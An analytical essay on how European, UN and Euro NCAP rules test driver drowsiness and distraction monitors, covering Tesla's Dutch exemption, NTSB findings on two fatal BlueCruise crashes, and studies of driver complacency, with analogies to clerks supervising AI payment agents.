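A drowsiness system that sounded an alarm every five minutes, whatever the driver was doing, would score 100% under these criteria. The regulation defines symbols for false alarms and correct silences, but no pass mark uses them. Only a general clause covers them, requiring a design that prevents or minimises errors in real driving. The European Commission's distraction annexes have a similar clause that mentions false positives by name. Their spot-check doesn't measure whether the system stays quiet while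 the driver looks where they should, though the system must classify the driver as undistracted for a while before each test.

Customers' annoyance already limits false alarms, since no manufacturer would sell a car that beeps every five minutes, and that may be why regulators left them out of the tests. But this limit may be weak, because drivers can turn off the warnings of both systems until the next start, and a buyer who tries the car for half an hour may not find out how often the warnings will come on a long journey.

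Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Dossier Guidance* (2025) shows what a limit could look like. It pairs each detection rate with a false-alert rate, but describes the figures as indicative, not as pass criteria.

| Driver's state | Indicative detection rate | Indicative false alerts per hour | One false alert in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One long look away | 80% (60% for eye movements to mirrors and instruments) | 0.05 | 20 hours |
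| Repeated short looks, or phone use | 60% | 0.05 | 20 hours |
| Drowsiness | 40% | 0.5 (including other impairment) | 2 hours |
| Microsleep | 40% | 0.01 | 100 hours |
| Sleep | 40% | 0.005 | 200 hours |
| Unresponsive driver | 60% | 0.001 | 1,000 hours |

Even at these rates, most of the warnings a driver gets can be false. Suppose someone becomes dangerously sleepy once in every 50 hours of driving. At the indicative rates for drowsiness, the car gives 25 false alerts in that time and has a 40% chance of catching the one real spell, so about one alert in 63 is genuine. The rarer the problem, the more a system's usefulness depends on how often it gives false alarms. The clerk with three wrong payments among 600 is in a similar position, and software that flagged lapses in checking would have to be right far more often than this for people to take it seriously.

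Low rates are also hard to prove. The guidance suggests recording between 60 and 200 hours of driving in total. As a rule of thumb, if nothing happens in *n* hours, one can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below 3/*n* per hour. After 200 hours without a false alert, that limit is 0.015 per hour, which is 15 times the indicative rate for false unresponsive-driver alerts. These false alerts matter most, because stopping a car on a motorway for no reason is dangerous, but 200 hours is too little driving to show that a system meets the indicative rate.

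The manufacturer's definition of distraction also determines which alerts are false. Euro NCAP counts an alert as false if the driver's behaviour does not meet that definition. For example, a warning after two seconds is false if the system is supposed to warn after three.

### Were the low pass marks justified?

The European Commission says its pass marks for drowsiness warnings had to be "realistic and attainable" because drowsiness is measured indirectly, people show it in different ways, and the technology was relatively immature. It says the requirements also had to be technology-neutral, to encourage new kinds of system.

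The technology's immaturity was a real problem when TRL prepared the groundwork for the distraction rule. According to the European Commission's report, Euro NCAP told TRL that manufacturers needed more time to get used to the technology before anyone regulated it. For *Status of Driver State Monitoring Technologies and Validation Methods*, a report for a British government agency, Deans, Guy and colleagues (2025) interviewed fleet operators and suppliers, who said that driver monitoring had improved greatly in the previous two or three years, especially in camera-based systems. They attributed this partly to regulation and consumer ratings. By their account, then, the legal minimum helped to improve the technology, even though it now looks modest beside the newer systems.

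Yet Euro NCAP's indicative detection rate for drowsiness is still 40%, four years after the regulation. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the test conditions differ. But Euro NCAP exists to reward better cars, so its use of 40% makes it hard to call the EU's figure scandalously low. The EU's averaging and its lack of a limit on false alarms are harder to defend.

Technology neutrality does not justify either of them. It is a reason not to prescribe a camera or a steering sensor, and perhaps not to set a detection rate that only one kind of sensor can reach, but a manufacturer can count false alarms with any sensor. The regulation is not fully neutral anyway, because it requires the system to analyse vehicle signals and treats physiological measurements as a supplement.

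There is a better argument for the low pass mark, which the Commission does not make. Every detector has a setting that trades misses against false alarms. With a pass mark of 80% and no limit on false alarms, manufacturers would have had to make their systems so sensitive that drivers would have switched them off. A mark of 40% allows a less sensitive setting but does not require one, so it is a crude way to control false alarms. Setting both a pass mark and a limit on false alarms would work better, but it would take many more hours of test driving.

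### Tests the manufacturer cannot fully predict

Euro NCAP gives cars points, which turn into star ratings, rather than approving them. A manufacturer may leave out a feature and accept a lower score, so Euro NCAP can set harder tests than a regulator, who has to set a level that every car on the market can reach. Driver monitoring now matters much more to the rating. Auto Express reports that drowsiness and distraction alerts were worth two points before 2026 and are now worth 25.

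Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) requires the system to recognise different ways of looking away. In an "owl" movement the driver turns their head, and in a "lizard" movement only the eyes move. Lizard movements are harder to detect with a camera that relies on head position. In a third type, the body lean, the driver reaches into the passenger's footwell or turns towards the back seat. The system gets the points for a movement type only if it covers every location listed for that type. The locations include the side windows and the passenger's face, which are outside the area that the EU's distraction rule requires a car to monitor.

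The protocol also covers repeated short looks, which the EU's timers don't count. The standard definition is a total of ten seconds of looking away within any 30 seconds. A driver who keeps looking down for three seconds and up for one would reach that total after 13 seconds. Detecting phone use can earn a separate five points. Half of these are for detecting a phone in the driver's lap, on a knee or in a dashboard holder, and half are for harder cases, such as a phone held up in front of the windscreen or the instruments.

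The EU's spot-check starts with a face that is easy for the system to monitor, but Euro NCAP requires the system to work for drivers aged 16 to 80, of all skin tones, and with long beards, clear glasses or face masks. The system is allowed to stop working when the driver has very dark sunglasses, a hat or hair over the eyes, provided the car informs the driver within ten seconds.

The manufacturer supplies evidence for all this in a dossier at least two months before testing, and a laboratory then checks part of it. For each movement type, Euro NCAP randomly picks at least half of the places the manufacturer claims to cover, excluding looks that are part of driving. The driver also wears a randomly chosen accessory for each test: a baseball cap, a close-fitting hat, dark sunglasses or a face mask. The manufacturer knows the full list but not which items will be picked, so the only safe preparation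 is to make the system work for all of them. A Euro NCAP representative, discussing the assessment of driver assistance, told Auto Express that with any fixed set of rules "you can find a trick to beat it".

Euro NCAP assesses false alarms during a drive on public roads. The test driver notes every irrelevant warning, such as a distraction alert while they were watching the road. Euro NCAP may withhold or withdraw the points for a feature that causes serious problems of driver acceptance. This is a judgement with no numerical threshold, but the EU procedures have nothing like it.

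The points scheme has a cleverer way to deal with false alarms. Long looks at a mirror or the instruments are sometimes dangerous, but drivers resent being warned about them. Euro NCAP gives points if the car makes its collision warning, emergency braking or lane-keeping support more sensitive during such looks, and none for warning the driver about them. The change in collision warning or braking has to come within a second. A driver who had a good reason to look never notices it. An accounts system could similarly hold more payments for a second check whenever the clerk is approving them unusually fast, without telling the clerk.

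These tests also have limits. For drowsiness, Euro NCAP relies mainly on the manufacturer's dossier and only reserves the right to investigate in practice. The laboratory also tests each gaze location with very few glances, so random selection makes the test harder to prepare for but does not measure reliability any better than the EU's spot-check does.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) runs the corresponding American programme. According to Deans and colleagues, its protocols, like Euro NCAP's, are meant to encourage manufacturers to fit better driver monitoring.

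### The EU's tests become UN regulations

Both EU rules have now served as models for UN regulations. In March 2026, governments adopted UN Regulation No. 182 on drowsiness warnings alongside No. 183 on distraction, again by 35 votes to none. No. 182 follows the 2021 EU regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System* (2026). Both UN regulations were expected to enter into force on 20 October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29* (2026).

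The drafting group deliberately copied the EU. Australia's experts presented the group's work in April 2025 and explained that the requirements should apply internationally and align with both EU regulations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *IWG Driver Drowsiness and distraction warning systems (DDADWS)* (2025). This lets manufacturers design one system for many markets, but a test designed around the technology of 2021 becomes harder to change once many governments have to agree.

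The drafting group plans to submit a new version of the drowsiness regulation in October 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It already has some material for a stricter test. The 2025 papers listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* include one from Toyota on having observers rate drowsiness from video, which could replace self-rating, and one from Loughborough on the sensitivity and specificity of fatigue detection. Specificity is the share of periods with an alert driver in which the system correctly gives no warning. Setting a minimum for it would give the drowsiness test a limit on false alarms, which the EU left out.

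## Audits, exemptions and reporting after approval

Random choice makes a test harder to prepare for, but a manufacturer can still build a product that detects when it is being tested, as Volkswagen did. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that software in the company's diesel cars used the steering wheel's position, the speed and the air pressure to work out whether the car was on a laboratory test stand, where the wheels turn but nobody steers. The cars cleaned their exhaust fully only in the laboratory, and on the road they gave off up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars had the software. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust while driving on ordinary roads.

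European rules then changed in much the same direction. Since September 2017, new types of car have had to pass an emissions test on public roads as well as the laboratory test. In 2018 the European Union replaced its type-approval directive with a regulation on "approval and market surveillance". It requires each member state to test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 it registered the year before. It also entitles authorities and technical services to see any software and algorithms they need to judge a vehicle.

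A driver-monitoring system could cheat in the same way. In the EU's spot-check for distraction warnings, the driver watches the road for 15 seconds and then stares at one knee. Software could learn to recognise this sequence, so an authority needs evidence from outside the test.

### The file and the audit

Under UN Regulation No. 171, validation of a driver control assistance system (DCAS) consists of an audit, physical tests and monitoring of cars in use. A manufacturer may add computer simulations but must show that they are credible.

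The audit starts from a documentation package in which the manufacturer commits to a description of the product. The package lists each feature, the speeds and road types it works on, the conditions for switching it on, and the ways a driver can override it. It also states which signs of driver disengagement the car monitors and how. UNECE (2024) provides a model form for the assessors and a declaration of the system's capabilities.

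Assessors examine both the company's processes for finding and controlling risks from design through use (its safety management system) and the measures it has built into the car against those risks (its safety concept). For AI agents that prepare payments, a similar file would state which payments they may handle and up to what sum, how the clerk stops them, and what the software counts as a sign of poor checking.

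An audit can find problems that a track test would miss, such as a company ignoring its own engineers' warnings. But its findings depend on the assessor's skill and describe the company only at the time of the audit. A 2026 proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would require manufacturers to show at least every three years that their safety management system still complies.

### Reports from the road

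After approval, the manufacturer has to notify the authority as soon as practical of any safety-critical occurrence it learns of, if the system was on at the time or within the previous five seconds. The first notice may give only the place, the time and the type of accident. The manufacturer then investigates. If the system's operation was probably one of the causes and the design needs changing, the manufacturer must also say how it intends to change it. The authority has to inform its counterparts in other countries only when a remedy is necessary.

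This procedure can miss design faults that weaken supervision. If the car drifts towards a barrier and the driver, looking at a phone, does not correct it, the manufacturer may conclude that the driver caused the crash. But the driver may have stopped watching because the system had worked perfectly for months, and in that case the design contributed too. Similarly, if an accounts office recorded every wrong payment a clerk approved as the clerk's mistake, it would lose information about whether the system's design had contributed.

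The manufacturer also reports at least once a year. The regulation lists the minimum contents, and few of them say much about supervision.

| What the yearly report counts | What it reveals about supervision |
| --- | --- |
| Safety-critical occurrences known to the manufacturer | Little, because it mixes the system's errors with drivers' failures to correct them |
| Cars with the system, and distance driven with it active and passive | Nothing alone, but it turns the other counts into rates |
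| Driver unavailability responses | How often drivers ignored every warning |
| Times the system or a feature switched itself off, by reason | How often drivers had to take over because the system gave up |
| Share of distance with the driver's chosen speed limit above the one the system had determined | How often drivers chose to go faster than the system's limit |

The list omits the most useful figures: how many times the system asked drivers to look back at the road, which would show how often attention lapses, and how many times drivers corrected the system, which would show whether they catch its errors. The authority and the manufacturer may agree on additional contents, so an authority could ask for both figures without waiting for an amendment.

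Software updates complicate oversight after approval, because a manufacturer can change an approved car overnight. UN Regulation No. 156 requires manufacturers to assess whether an update affects anything that an authority has approved. Regulation No. 171 also requires the yearly report to distinguish between versions if the system has changed significantly. Otherwise, combined figures for the year could hide three bad months after an update behind nine good months before it.

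### Tesla's exemption

On 10 April 2026 RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD Supervised, which Tesla now sells in Europe as Tesla Assisted Driving. The system steers, brakes, changes lanes, turns at junctions and drives round roundabouts, in towns as well as on motorways, but it is still a level 2 system. RDW says drivers may let go of the wheel, but sensors check whether their eyes are on the road and their hands are free to take over.

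The system does not comply with all of Regulation No. 171, so RDW combined that regulation with an exemption under Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law. *ADAS L2 developments*, a presentation by two RDW officials (Gouweleeuw and Mostert, 2026), lists the conditions for such an exemption. The manufacturer must explain why a new technology is incompatible with the rules, describe the measures that make it at least as safe as the waived requirements would, and prove this with test results. Such an approval is valid at first only in the country that grants it. Ford had already used Article 39 for BlueCruise, its hands-off system for motorways.

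FSD Supervised is an end-to-end system, in which one large machine-learning model turns sensor data into steering and braking commands. According to Gouweleeuw and Mostert, such a model can't always be held to specific limits in practice, and testers have trouble repeating a test under the same conditions. Tesla's summary of its evidence, *Article 39*, lists five exemptions the company requested. Two would let the car skip hands-on requests and start manoeuvres by itself, on highways and on other roads, as long as it can monitor the driver visually. Another concerns sideways acceleration, and a fourth would let the car exceed the detected speed limit in certain cases to suit the traffic around it. The fifth would let the car start a manoeuvre regardless of the driver's detected state, even while warning the driver to pay attention.

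The end-to-end design is a reasonable argument for relaxing the acceleration limits but a poor one for granting the last request. A simple check outside the model could block a lane change whenever the camera registers an inattentive driver, whatever the model planned. Tesla might answer that staying in the lane can also be dangerous, for instance where the lane ends, but that would justify an exception only for such places. Outside checks can also constrain AI agents. Payment software can block any payment the clerk hasn't approved, whichever model prepared it, even though nobody can predict everything a model will do.

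RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 18 months of work. RDW spent over 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads, including in busy cities and extreme weather, and made more than 1,000 test runs with its own equipment. It also used data from 1.8 million km of European driving with the system, checked how Tesla had collected its data, and had its own experts review the company's statistics. For now, RDW requires monthly reports instead of yearly ones.

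By June, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million km "without any relevant incidents", according to RDW. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because RDW's explanation doesn't define a relevant incident or give the share of the distance that the system drove. If fatal crashes happen once in 200 million km of ordinary driving, a system that doubled the risk would still have a 79% chance of covering 24 million km without one. The cars had also averaged only about 600 km each, which gave drivers little time to become complacent. By late November RDW had still not needed to intervene over relevant incidents, according to TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026).

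### Recognition and the vote

Other member states may recognise a provisional approval without waiting for the EU as a whole. Lithuania, Estonia, Belgium and Denmark had done so by the end of June, although ETSC (2026) reports that the Danish motoring association FDM found a serious error in the system's behaviour. Finland followed in November (Vimal, *Finland approves Tesla driver assistance system*, 2026). Reuters counts nearly a dozen such countries, the most populous being Italy (*EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech*, 2026).

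The larger countries objected, especially to a setting that let drivers exceed the speed limit by up to 50%. ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) called on governments to reject this setting and a second speed function. Germany offered its vote in return for a cap of 10% and a new name, according to IT之家's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026). Tesla made both changes, and the setting now also returns to zero each time the car starts.

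RDW approved the changes in early November and concluded that it did not have to amend the original approval, because the same conditions still applied. That is sensible for an update that makes a product more cautious. It also means that the 50% setting had passed an assessment lasting more than 18 months and was removed because of pressure from other governments.

EU governments may decide whether to approve Tesla's assisted driving system across the EU on 15 December 2026, when the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles is due to meet. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A rejection would invalidate the national approvals. France, formerly one of the sharpest critics, will vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). Tesla has tightened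 its driver monitoring in response to the objections, and the French transport ministry has asked for closer monitoring of how the system performs in France. Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* reported on 2 December that the European Commission still expected safety changes before any EU-wide approval.

### What the comparison can show about supervision

To judge whether the system was safe enough, RDW compared data from test vehicles that had it, driven in Europe, with data from recent Teslas that didn't. Such a comparison can show whether driver and car together crash less often, but not how well the driver supervises.

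The crash rate is the product of how often the system makes a dangerous error and what share of those errors the driver misses. Suppose the system makes one dangerous error every 10,000 km. Test drivers who miss one error in 1,000 would crash once every 10 million km, and would probably get through RDW's 1.8 million km without a crash. Owners who miss one in 100 would crash once every million km with the same software. The crash rate can also hide a decline in driver supervision, because it stays the same if errors become ten times rarer but drivers miss ten times as large a share of them.

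It therefore matters a lot who was driving. Tesla says that its European data on the system comes from engineering drivers it trains to use the system with as little human input as possible, while customers drove the comparison cars. Tesla also submitted results from demonstration drives with people who weren't trained safety drivers, and says these results agree with the engineers' results. But short demonstrations don't cover the months in which an owner gets used to the system.

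In any case, Article 39 sets a different standard, which is that the system must be as safe as it would be under the waived requirements. The direct test would run the same cars with the same software, half with hands-on requests and blocked manoeuvres and half without. A comparison with cars that lack the system doesn't isolate the effect of the waiver.

Tesla's North American crash figures share this limitation. Drivers using the system had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions per mile than drivers of other Teslas with active safety features, depending on road type. Tesla warns that the figures do not control for traffic density, weather or time of day, which may all affect when drivers turn the system on.

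Some of Tesla's evidence does concern attention directly. In about two months of 2025, its cars in North America made 513 million lane changes with the system on, and only 2.5% of these came within seven seconds after a driver-monitoring warning. Tesla interprets this as a sign that drivers were highly attentive. But 2.5% is still about 13 million lane changes, and the measure misses any lapse that doesn't trigger a warning before the lane change, such as when a driver looks down just before the car moves over.

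A second study tracked the gaze of engineering drivers in Europe during 28,307 lane changes. Before the car crossed the line to the right, 91.8% of drivers using the system had made at least one relevant check, compared with 81.4% of those driving manually. For lane changes to the left, the figures were 92.4% and 90.7%. This measure is closer to what a regulator wants to know, but the study counted a glance at the screen as a relevant check, and Regulation No. 171 does not count the screen as a relevant area.

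Tesla also found a third as many signs of fatigue per mile among highway drivers who used the system as among those who drove themselves. Both counts came from Tesla's own driver monitor, so the result depends on the monitor recognising fatigue equally well in both groups. None of these studies measured how many of the system's errors the drivers caught. Similarly, an accounts office that compared its losses before and after introducing AI agents would not learn how many of the agents' errors the clerk caught.

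### The dispute over the evidence

Six days after the approval, Mütze sent RDW nine questions on behalf of ETSC. In *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), he asked for public evidence that the system improves safety beyond what compulsory features such as automatic emergency braking achieve. He also asked how reliably the car detects a driver holding a phone, and how RDW had assessed overreliance over weeks and months of use.

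RDW replies that manufacturers give it commercially sensitive information and that it is as transparent as the law allows. Commercial sensitivity is a fair reason to withhold source code and design documents, but a much less convincing reason to withhold test results, such as the share of distracted drivers the monitor detects. A competitor would learn little from these results about how to build a monitor. Tesla's published summary shows that a company can disclose a good deal, although it leaves the details of driver monitoring to a separate report.

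Secrecy also makes a regulator's claims hard to check. In April RDW called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems" because of its strict driver monitoring. In June it called the system "at least as safe". Outsiders can't tell whether the evidence changed or only the wording did.

In June, Reuters' *Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) reported that Tesla had shown Dutch and Swedish regulators statistics that independent researchers regarded as misleading marketing. The Dutch infrastructure minister replied that the approval was not based on these statistics, according to Stockopedia's *Dutch transportation minister defends Tesla FSD approval*. RDW said it had relied partly on Tesla's data but had also tested independently, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety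 data* (2026).

ETSC also pointed to two US federal investigations into FSD, one over traffic violations such as running red lights and another over failures to warn drivers when camera visibility is poor. RDW's general position is that the American and European versions are not comparable. If so, Tesla's North American statistics are also weaker evidence about safety in Europe, and approval has to be justified mainly by the much smaller European data.

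The procedure is also disputed. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* criticises the committee for meeting in private and giving outsiders no formal way to contribute. Under Article 40 of the same law, an EU-wide authorisation obliges the Commission to amend the underlying regulation to match, so a vote on one company's product can decide the rules for everyone. Gouweleeuw and Mostert describe Article 40 as the start of a public discussion with all stakeholders, but that discussion comes after the approval, when thousands of cars already have the system and governments will find it harder to say no.

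ETSC's strongest complaint is that the EU has no equivalent of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes independently of the regulator. When a Swiss representative asked in July how monitoring would work in countries that had adopted the Dutch approval, RDW said it would contact the authorities there and discuss the situation. That would not be an independent investigation, because RDW would be helping to judge a system it had approved itself.

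### From fixed tests to safety cases

Similar difficulties with fixed tests have shaped the UN's rules for cars that need no supervisor. On 24 June 2026, governments adopted UN Regulation No. 185 on automated driving systems. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), such a system must be at least as safe as a competent human driver and pose no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer must support this with simulations, track tests and trials on real roads, and the car must store data for later investigation.

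The regulation centres on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is safe enough for a stated use. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told governments that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

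For the accounts office, the main claim of a safety case might be that wrong payments rarely leave the firm. Three smaller claims would support it: the agents prepare few wrong payments, the clerk catches most of those, and the software holds a payment when the clerk does not respond. Each claim needs its own evidence, so it would be obvious if a file had plenty of data on the agents' accuracy but none on the clerk.

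Safety cases suit products that, like AI agents, meet more situations than any list of tests could cover. But the manufacturer chooses the argument and the evidence, so the authority has to notice what is missing. Competent authorities may also disagree, as the Netherlands and Germany did over Tesla's speed setting. The UN drafters are preparing a guidance document on interpreting the new regulation, which should reduce such disagreements.

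A safety case can also contain fixed limits. The argument over Tesla's speed setting lasted for months while governments debated whether the system was safe overall. It moved forward once Germany named 10% as a figure, which any inspector can check from the driver's seat.

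## Whether monitored drivers stay attentive

A monitoring system can pass all these tests and still make little difference on the road. The tests show that the car warns a driver who looks away. To prevent a crash, the driver must also respond to the warning and watch the road long enough to notice a hazard and act on it. Suppose a system detects 80% of dangerous lapses, drivers look up after 90% of the warnings, and half of those who look up take in what is ahead. Drivers then regain awareness of the road in only 36% of dangerous lapses, even though the maker can accurately report a detection rate of 80%.

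There is good evidence on what monitors detect and some on how drivers respond, but very little on whether monitoring reduces crashes.

### Two crashes with a working monitor

The most detailed evidence comes from *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board, which can recommend changes but not order them. The report covers two crashes from early 2024 in which a Ford Mustang Mach-E was using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-off driving system.

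BlueCruise tracks the driver's eyes with a camera on the steering column. If the driver doesn't look at the windscreen for five seconds, it gives a warning. If the driver is looking at the instruments, the warning is only visual at first, and a sound follows three seconds later, at eight seconds. The car brakes if the driver ignores all the warnings. US law required none of this, but the five and eight seconds match the longest times that UN Regulation No. 171 allows for the same steps.

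Both Fords hit stationary vehicles at night, and three people died. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered. Ford designed its cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 105 km/h, because at long range the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a car. Ford also told the NTSB that it would not expect the emergency braking of current cars to react in such conditions, so avoiding the crashes depended on the drivers.

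| | San Antonio, 24 February 2024 | Philadelphia, 3 March 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed at impact | 120 km/h (limit 113) | 117 km/h (limit 72, in roadworks) |
| Gaze in the last five seconds, as recorded | On the car's central screen for 4 seconds, on the road for 1 | On the road throughout |
| The monitor's classification | Attentive, with medium to high confidence | Attentive, with high confidence |
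| Warnings to look at the road | 29 and 8 seconds before impact | 26 seconds before impact |
| Likely distraction | Directions to a charging station | A phone held at the top of the steering wheel |
| Ford driver and alcohol | Police saw no signs of intoxication | Estimated at about twice the legal standard |
| Deaths | 1 | 2 |

In San Antonio the road was straight and lit, and the stopped Honda was in view for about 400 metres, or 12 seconds. In the last five seconds before the crash, the driver looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and after each look he glanced at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. A 0.2-second look at the road was enough to restart BlueCruise's five-second count, so the driver was never close to a warning. The software classified him as attentive until he hit the Honda.

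The UN regulation's time limits have the same gap, and only the manufacturer's own strategy against repeated short looks can close it. In one real case, a driver who alternated long looks at a screen with glimpses of the road killed somebody.

NTSB estimated that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. That slightly overstates the share of time he spent looking away, because most of the look that triggered the first warning happened before the 30 seconds began. The share is still large when the total is spread over 34 to 37 seconds.

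The alternative limit of two seconds in total within any six would have produced a warning 11 to 14 seconds before the impact instead of eight, at about the time the Honda came into view. It would have produced another no later than 2.6 seconds before the impact, with 87 metres to go. The first warning might have saved the Honda driver. But this limit would also produce far more warnings on every ordinary journey, including many for drivers reading a map with nothing in front of them.

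### The phone in front of the road

In the Philadelphia record, the driver appears attentive, with eyes forward for five seconds and no reason for a warning. But a still picture the camera took two seconds before the crash shows the driver's left hand holding a dark, straight-edged object near the top of the steering wheel, with the thumb wrapped around it.

NTSB's investigators rebuilt the scene in a parked Mach-E at a Ford site. They sat a man of similar height in the driver's seat, had him hold a phone where the object had been, and asked him to look at it. The monitor recorded his gaze as "Front Windshield" whether he held the phone upright or sideways. When he looked at the top of the steering wheel with no phone there, it correctly recorded that he was looking at the instruments. The camera faces the driver from the steering column, so it cannot see anything between the top of the wheel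 and the windscreen.

This example involved only one man in a stationary car, but it is enough to show that a blind spot exists. It does not establish that the driver in Philadelphia was reading her phone. NTSB never got access to the phone, and the network's records show only that she was not calling or texting at the time.

Alcohol makes her case harder to interpret. NTSB estimated from a hospital test that her blood alcohol at the time of the crash was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, against a legal standard of 0.08, and a later test also found cannabis. Someone that drunk can look straight at a stopped car and fail to react, and the gaze record would be the same as for a sober driver reading a phone. Driving above the posted limit also cut her clear view from nearly eight seconds to five, and another car swerving out of the lane may have shortened it further. The monitor was certainly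 flawed, but it is unclear how much that flaw contributed to these two deaths.

BlueCruise's monitor was not designed to detect drunkenness or sleepiness. Ford has a separate drowsiness warning, but it relies on variations in the driver's steering, so it works only while the driver is steering. The EU's drowsiness warnings have the same weakness. They lose their main evidence when the car does the steering, which is when a bored driver is most likely to nod off.

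### The recommendations and Ford's reply

NTSB asked NHTSA to require monitors that warn drivers when short looks away from the road add up, distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object held in front of it, and time their warnings to keep each look away short. It asked Ford to make the same changes in its new cars, stop drivers from switching off emergency braking during assisted driving, and tighten a setting that lets drivers cruise at up to 32 km/h above the speed limit. The remaining recommendations concern recording data, notifying manufacturers of crashes, and federal guidelines for assistance systems. NTSB (2026) sent its letters in April and asked for replies within 90 days.

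These requests are sensible, but none contains a number. No laboratory can test a duty as broad as making a monitor "capable of minimizing driver disengagement", and NTSB leaves the difficult task of choosing limits to NHTSA.

Ford spokesperson Amy Mast, quoted by ArcaMax, said the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". This is fair, and it is the most worrying thing about the case, because the monitor did what Ford had designed it to do. Mast also said that Ford would seriously consider the recommendations, and that alcohol "was a key factor in these incidents". The plural is misleading, because the drunk driver in San Antonio was in the stopped Honda. His drinking may explain why the Honda was stopped in the middle lane, but not why the Ford driver failed to see it.

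Both drivers responded to BlueCruise's warnings in the half-minute before the fatal crashes. In San Antonio, neither warning reached the next stage, which means the driver looked up each time. In Philadelphia, the driver's eyes were back on the road within three seconds. All three warnings would pass a test of whether warnings make drivers look up.

### How drivers adapt

Many studies have found that drivers do more unrelated tasks, and look away from the road for longer, when assistance is on. Easy roads may explain part of the difference, because drivers tend to switch assistance on there and might fiddle with the radio more there anyway. Studies that follow the same drivers over time partly address this problem.

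Reagan and colleagues (2021), whose work NTSB cites, lent cars to 20 people for four weeks. The ten who drove a Volvo with lane centring were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the month as at the beginning. Once used to the system, they were over 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove unaided. Ten people are too few for a precise figure, but the direction of the effect matches later work. Reagan and colleagues (2025) compared generations of one manufacturer's system and found considerably more distraction with the newer one, which could steer for longer without a break.

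A test that certifies a monitor once, before sale, measures it with a driver on the first day, so it doesn't capture the risk from a driver in the second month who has a better car.

Reminders do have an effect. Mueller and colleagues (2025) recorded 14 people driving a Tesla with Autopilot, the company's older assistance system, for a month. Over roughly 12,000 miles, the drivers received 3,858 warnings to put their hands on the wheel, about one every three minutes at motorway speed. They usually responded within a few seconds by nudging the wheel, and warnings escalated less often after the first week. Their compliance rate would look excellent, but they had also learned how little they needed to do and went on doing other things between reminders.

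In one extreme case, Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the journey before a Tesla hit a lorry near Williston, Florida, in 2016. The car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

An accounts office would see the same pattern if its software prompted a clerk every few minutes to confirm that they were still checking invoices. The clerk would soon respond very quickly, but the office would have to look at the invoices to find out whether the prompts had improved the checking.

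### Looking without acting

The best experiment on this point is by Victor and colleagues (2018), who had 76 people supervise a car on a test track for about half an hour. The car drove itself almost perfectly until it failed to avoid an obstacle in its lane, either a stationary car or a large bag. Some participants received reminders to keep their eyes on the road or their hands on the wheel, and some received explicit instructions about the system's limits.

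The reminders got people to watch the road and hold the wheel. Even so, 21 of the 76 participants (28%) crashed while looking at the obstacle, which they had seen but expected the car to handle.

A gaze camera could not have helped these 21 people, because they were already looking where they should. The result comes from a test track, where participants may have trusted the organisers not to let them crash, so 28% is probably higher than the rate on a public road. Still, more than a quarter of the participants is too many to dismiss. The equivalent in the accounts office is a clerk who notices that a supplier's bank details have changed and assumes that the agents have already checked them.

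Experience with a system can produce this expectation even when drivers have read the manual. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024) surveyed owners of cars with driver assistance from three manufacturers. None of the cars was self-driving, but 12% to 52% of owners, depending on the make, were comfortable treating theirs as fully self-driving. These owners also reported doing more non-driving activities at the wheel. Because the makes differed so much, the design of the assistance may matter as much as the design of the monitor.

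Rare hazards are also easy to miss. In a laboratory study by Wolfe and colleagues (2019), people could recognise a hazard in a quarter to half a second of driving video, but half of the clips contained one. When Kosovicheva and colleagues (2022) put hazards in only 1% of clips, viewers missed sudden, obvious ones 57% of the time. The San Antonio driver last looked at the road for 0.2 seconds, on a quiet motorway where he had no reason to expect a stopped car. The errors the invoice clerk must catch are rarer still, at one in 200 invoices, although the clerk has 42 seconds to check each invoice.

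Drivers do not regain full attention as soon as they look back at the road. In a driving simulator, Horrey and Wickens (2007) made a hazard appear just after drivers looked back, about 2.5 seconds from a collision. Drivers who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds reacted in 1.5 seconds on average and never crashed. After looks of more than 1.6 seconds, they took two seconds and sometimes crashed. A monitor that resets its timer as soon as the eyes return therefore treats the driver as attentive too early. Euro NCAP's count of repeated looks resets only after the driver has watched the road for two seconds, which fits this evidence much better than a reset after 0.2 seconds.

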